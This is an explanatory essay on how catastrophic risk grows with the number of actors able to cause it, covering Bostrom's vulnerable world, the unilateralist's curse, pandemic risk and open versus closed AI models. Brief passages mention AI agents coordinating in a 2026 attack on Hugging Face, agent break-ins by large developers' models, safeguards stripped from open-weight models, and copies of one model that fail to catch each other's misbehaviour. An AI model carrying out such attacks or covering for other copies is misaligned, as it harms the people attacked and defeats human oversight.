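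## Dangers that many could cause and dangers that only a few could

The tournament's forecasters gave one probability for each danger. That probability depends on how many people or groups could cause the disaster and how likely each is to do it. A measure that reduces one of these may not change the other, so it helps to consider them separately. Governments can threaten or bargain with nine nuclear-armed states, but not with tens of thousands of biologists whose names they don't know.

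Suppose that n actors are each able to cause a catastrophe, that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that a particular actor does not cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The yearly chances in the second column below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

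| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one in a year | In fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 states | 0.1% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 30,000 people | one in a million | 3% | 78% |
| 300,000 people | one in a million | 26% | almost 100% |

Each person in this example is a thousand times less dangerous than each state, but 30,000 of them together are about three times as dangerous as the nine states. When the total risk is small, it is roughly n × p, so ten times as many people bring nearly ten times the risk.

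In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation might last. His p covers accidents and folly as well as malice. A civilisation has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(n × p) years, so for even odds of lasting a thousand years, n × p must stay below 0.0007. Sotos counted only two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, so each could have a yearly chance of doing so of up to 0.035 per cent. For biotechnology, he counted the roughly 180,000 people who published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had the means, the yearly chance for each would have to be below about one in 260 million.

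Sotos concedes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. His long-range results also depend on treating p as known. If p for the 300,000 people is equally likely to be two in a million or practically zero, the average is still one in a million. But the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years drops from nearly 100 per cent to about 50, because there may be hardly anyone who would cause one. His forecast that human civilisation will probably last only decades to centuries is therefore much less reliable than the simpler point that risk grows with the number of actors.

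### Crises and copycats

The figure of 0.9 per cent for nine states assumes that each decides independently, but governments base decisions about nuclear war mainly on what they think their enemies are about to do. In a crisis, each side's preparations frighten the other, so the chance of a launch rises for both at once.

Counting pairs of rivals may be more realistic than counting states. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more. Most pairs, such as Britain and France, have nothing to fight about. A new nuclear state with a nuclear-armed enemy next door could add much more danger than the formula implies, and one without enemies could add much less. Counting pairs also shows why diplomacy can be so effective, since a single settlement may make two governments less dangerous.

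Individuals influence each other too. A successful attack would give others the idea, and published instructions would make everyone who read them more capable at the same time. People with dangerous skills are also not a random sample of the population. Someone who wants to kill on a large scale may train for it, but years of scientific training require patience and cooperation, which many would-be mass murderers lack. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a figure like one in a million is little better than a guess.

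### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. "By default" means in a world like the present one, where police can't watch everybody, states have no reliable way to solve shared problems, and some people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too.

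Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so his hypothesis concerns global catastrophes as well as existential ones. He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
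| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few murderous people are enough | "Easy nukes": a student can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to use them | "Safe first strike": whichever country attacks first can destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons |
| 2b | A great many people have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
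| 0 | People go ahead in good faith and are unlucky | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the Earth |

The formula fits Type 1 best, but how many attackers would be needed to cause a catastrophe depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, one success would be enough. Weapons that are very easy to make can be devastating even if each destroys only one city, because many people would use them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

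In Type 2a, a single actor with ordinary fears and ambitions is enough to cause a catastrophe. Type 2b doesn't need anyone capable of causing one alone, because the danger comes from the combined harm of many people's actions. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of their yearly income might be enough to persuade half the world to do something slightly harmful.

The feared famines of the 1970s and the year-2000 bug resembled Type 2b, since both arose from many people's small choices. Gas bombing and nuclear war belong with Type 2a. Atmospheric ignition looks like Type 0, but Bostrom points out that it might easily have become Type 2a. If the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of burning the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. AI developers are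 in a similar position if they believe their work might be catastrophic and expect their competitors to carry on without them.

Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, and his examples of black balls are all imaginary. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns of the harm from relying too much on governance. One possible remedy that Bostrom describes for Type 1 shows how serious that harm could be. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers could send police or a drone. A system meant to stop many people from causing a catastrophe could therefore create a new danger, because the few who controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else.

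### The most optimistic person decides

A large number of actors can be dangerous even if none of them is malicious or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everybody. Any one of them can go ahead with a project, and each will do so if it seems beneficial, but their estimates contain honest errors. A harmful project therefore goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member mistakenly thinks it is beneficial.

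Suppose that errors in judging a project's value follow a bell curve and that its true value is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, below zero. One person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. The formula is the same as before, but p is now the chance of an honest misjudgement.

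In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two imported rabbits because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other landowners could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. It is less clear that they were wrong than that Austin was.

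A vote would largely remove the problem. If five people judge the same harmful project, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will favour it, but only a 3 per cent chance that a majority will. Asilomar worked somewhat like a vote, because the biologists stopped their experiments until they could decide together. People who can't consult each other can still be more cautious. Under the paper's assumptions, each of two people should act only if they estimate the project's value to be at least about half a standard deviation above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

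The curse also works in reverse. If any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and good projects can fail. This problem affects treaties that every country must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice. Dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject their principle. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget those who did harm.

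The objection is convincing for whistle-blowing, because the people who know a government's secrets often share an interest in keeping them. It is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, such as posting the genome of a dangerous virus on the internet. By contrast, a scientist who proposes an unpopular theory and turns out to be wrong has usually done little damage.

### Thirty thousand people, or none

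Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to guard. People other than national leaders have sometimes been physically able to fire a weapon, as on the submarine B-59 in 1962, but the total number of people who could do so is still small.

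Pathogens used to be similar, because only states could afford programmes like the Soviet one. Kevin Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the US Congress that, as far as anybody knew, nobody had access to a weapon capable of causing a pandemic, but that thousands soon might. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus using the simplest published methods. He reached the figure in three steps:

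1. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over the previous twenty years.
2. At least three times as many scientists in fields such as bioengineering also worked with viruses. That makes 10,000.
3. The United States trained about a third of such scientists worldwide, which gives 30,000.

This is a reasonable but rough estimate of how many people have a certain training, since it counts some who have retired or never learned the methods. It is a poor guide to how many could start a pandemic, because Esvelt himself stresses that scientists knew of no virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic. Sotos's definition of n includes only people with everything they need, so n was zero.

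Both numbers can be right, and Esvelt worries about the difference between them. If somebody identified such a virus and published its genome, n could rise from zero to thousands almost at once. When he wrote, well-meaning researchers were looking for animal viruses of this kind and planned to publish a list so that others could prepare vaccines. The unilateralist's curse fits this case fairly closely, because many laboratories could publish, each might honestly believe that doing so would save lives, and any one of them could make the genome public on its own.

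The number of people with the skills is also growing. Esvelt cites evidence that other laboratories typically reproduce an advance in biotechnology after one year, undergraduates after five, and secondary-school pupils after twelve or thirteen. However, Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use germs as weapons failed even though it had a trained virologist, and the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues did badly with or without AI. Esvelt also has a stake in the subject because he co-founded organisations that promote protective measures, though he does not claim that a catastrophe is likely.

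### Four months behind

AI risk is both concentrated among a few companies and spread across many users. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of expensive chips, so only a few companies do it, and they can monitor how customers use the models. But other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run privately and alter to remove the safeguards.

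In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The difference was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months, and it reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

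Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer gap. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on the same index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter also warns that such comparisons use simple test programs, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch's index, the true gap is closer to eight months.

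Companies also use models internally before they release them, so open-weight models are further behind the best that exist than behind the best on sale. A general index also doesn't measure how well a model helps with a particular attack. Even so, an ability that only a few companies have today will probably be widely available within a year unless open-weight developers decide to withhold it. These developers are vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. If ten of them could each release a dangerous model and nine decide against it, the tenth can still make one available to everybody. Commercial rivalry makes it harder to hold back.

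### Does a swarm of agents count as one actor?

A company that runs ten thousand copies of an AI model could count as one actor or as ten thousand. Sotos would include machines in n if they had the means to end civilisation, but his formula requires actors to be independent, and copies of a model are not, because they share the same training and therefore the same faults.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten thousand copies has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 1 per cent. If they all share a hidden fault that a single event would trigger, the chance is still one in a million, but all ten thousand would fail at once. Counting the copies as one actor instead of ten thousand therefore makes a disaster look rarer and larger.

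The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell between a single actor and a set of independent ones. They coordinated with each other, but many other agents in contact with them took no part. In that respect they were more like a crowd, or governments in a crisis, than like 30,000 strangers.

Anyone who wants to prevent such attacks can focus on the company, because it can switch off every copy of the model or correct a fault in all of them, and inspectors know where to find it. None of this is true once somebody has stolen or published the model. Similar copies are also unreliable at monitoring each other, because a fault that causes one to misbehave may cause another to miss the misbehaviour.

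### Different remedies for few and many

States are fewer than other potential attackers and easier to deter with threats. Esvelt divides those who might want a pandemic weapon into four groups. He counts fewer than fifteen powerful nations and fewer than ten rogue states, and thinks threats can deter both. He counts more than a thousand extremists, who want to coerce somebody, and thinks threats can deter them only somewhat. He also counts more than a thousand zealots, who want mass death itself, and thinks threats don't deter them at all. The counts are rough, but the division is sensible, since states have the most to lose.

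Treaties and inspections also work better when there are few actors. Nine governments can meet, and a dozen companies can let evaluators into their offices. Even a modest change of attitude can help in a small group. Bostrom notes that the ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that get along as well as Finland and Sweden.

When there are many actors, making most of them more peaceful may achieve little. If people would otherwise attempt ten catastrophic attacks a year, halving that number still leaves a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one in a given year. If they would attempt only one a century, halving the number halves the risk. Bostrom doesn't know which case would apply to a future technology, but guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the danger from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent.

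Making everyone go through a few suppliers is often more effective. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine to make it. Esvelt estimates that secure screening of all orders could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction, from 30,000 people to 300, would lower the yearly risk from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the checks would be least likely to stop the most determined attackers.

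Fissile material is the most successful example of such a bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter rival states by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. For terrorists, they recommend instead tracking advanced chips (some of which could report their own location), protecting the strongest models from theft, and having companies block dangerous requests. These measures could keep new models from terrorists, but not models that developers have already published.

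Resilience helps however many attackers there are, because it reduces the harm from a successful attack. Esvelt recommends routine genetic sequencing that could detect any fast-spreading germ, good respirators for the workers who keep food, water and power flowing, and ultraviolet lamps that could remove more than 90 per cent of airborne germs within seconds. An effective defence lowers n in the formula, because fewer people can then cause a catastrophe. But Sotos points out that somebody must manufacture and install the defence before the attack, which takes much longer than inventing it.

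### Restrict AI or open it?

These remedies conflict when a technology is dangerous both when only a few people control it and when many do. Restricting access to AI leaves a few companies or governments with abilities that nobody else has, while opening access gives those abilities to everyone, including people who want to use them for murder.

The best argument for restriction is that publishing a model is irreversible, while a mistaken restriction can be lifted later. A company that finds that people are using its model to make weapons can add safeguards the same day or withdraw it, but no one can recall a published model from thousands of private computers. Restriction also keeps the number of actors low enough for inspection and agreements to work. And society may not be able to defend itself as quickly as attackers learn, especially against disease.

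The best argument for openness is that the few who would control AI under restriction could be dangerous themselves. Having few actors is reassuring only if each is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The known AI agent break-ins of 2026 were carried out by models from large developers, not by strangers using downloaded models. Concentrated AI would also make it easier for a small group to seize power and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restriction, warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence might build a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. That would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Makrehchi considers concentrated control over computing power, data and platforms the most significant risk of AI, sees open-source developers as a lasting counterweight, and recommends spreading power through open standards. Outsiders can also examine an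 open model for faults that its developer missed or concealed.

Critics of restriction also say, according to Hatz, that a club of advanced states controlling AI chips would deepen global inequality, as they say the nuclear regime has. One proposal she reviewed, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", tries to answer this objection with a bargain. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that didn't join.

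Suppose that five AI developers each have a 0.2 per cent chance a year of seizing power with AI or helping somebody else to do so, a total of about 1 per cent. Publishing their models would halve this risk, because others could resist, but would also give access to ten million people, ten of whom would attempt a catastrophic attack each year. The two risks balance if each attempt has one chance in 2,000 of succeeding. Publishing is therefore more dangerous if AI raises the chance of success above that, and safer if AI adds almost nothing to what attackers could do anyway. Much depends on how far AI helps attackers, known as uplift, which researchers can at least partly measure. The chance that a company or government would abuse a monopoly is much harder to measure, and differing views of it probably explain much of the disagreement.

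The answer may also differ from one ability to another. A developer could publish a model that is good at programming and translation but was not trained on dangerous biology. For computer security, a delay between closed and open models may be enough. If a company's model finds a flaw in widely used software, four months is often long enough to repair it before an open-weight model can find it too. That is much too short for biology, where even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year.
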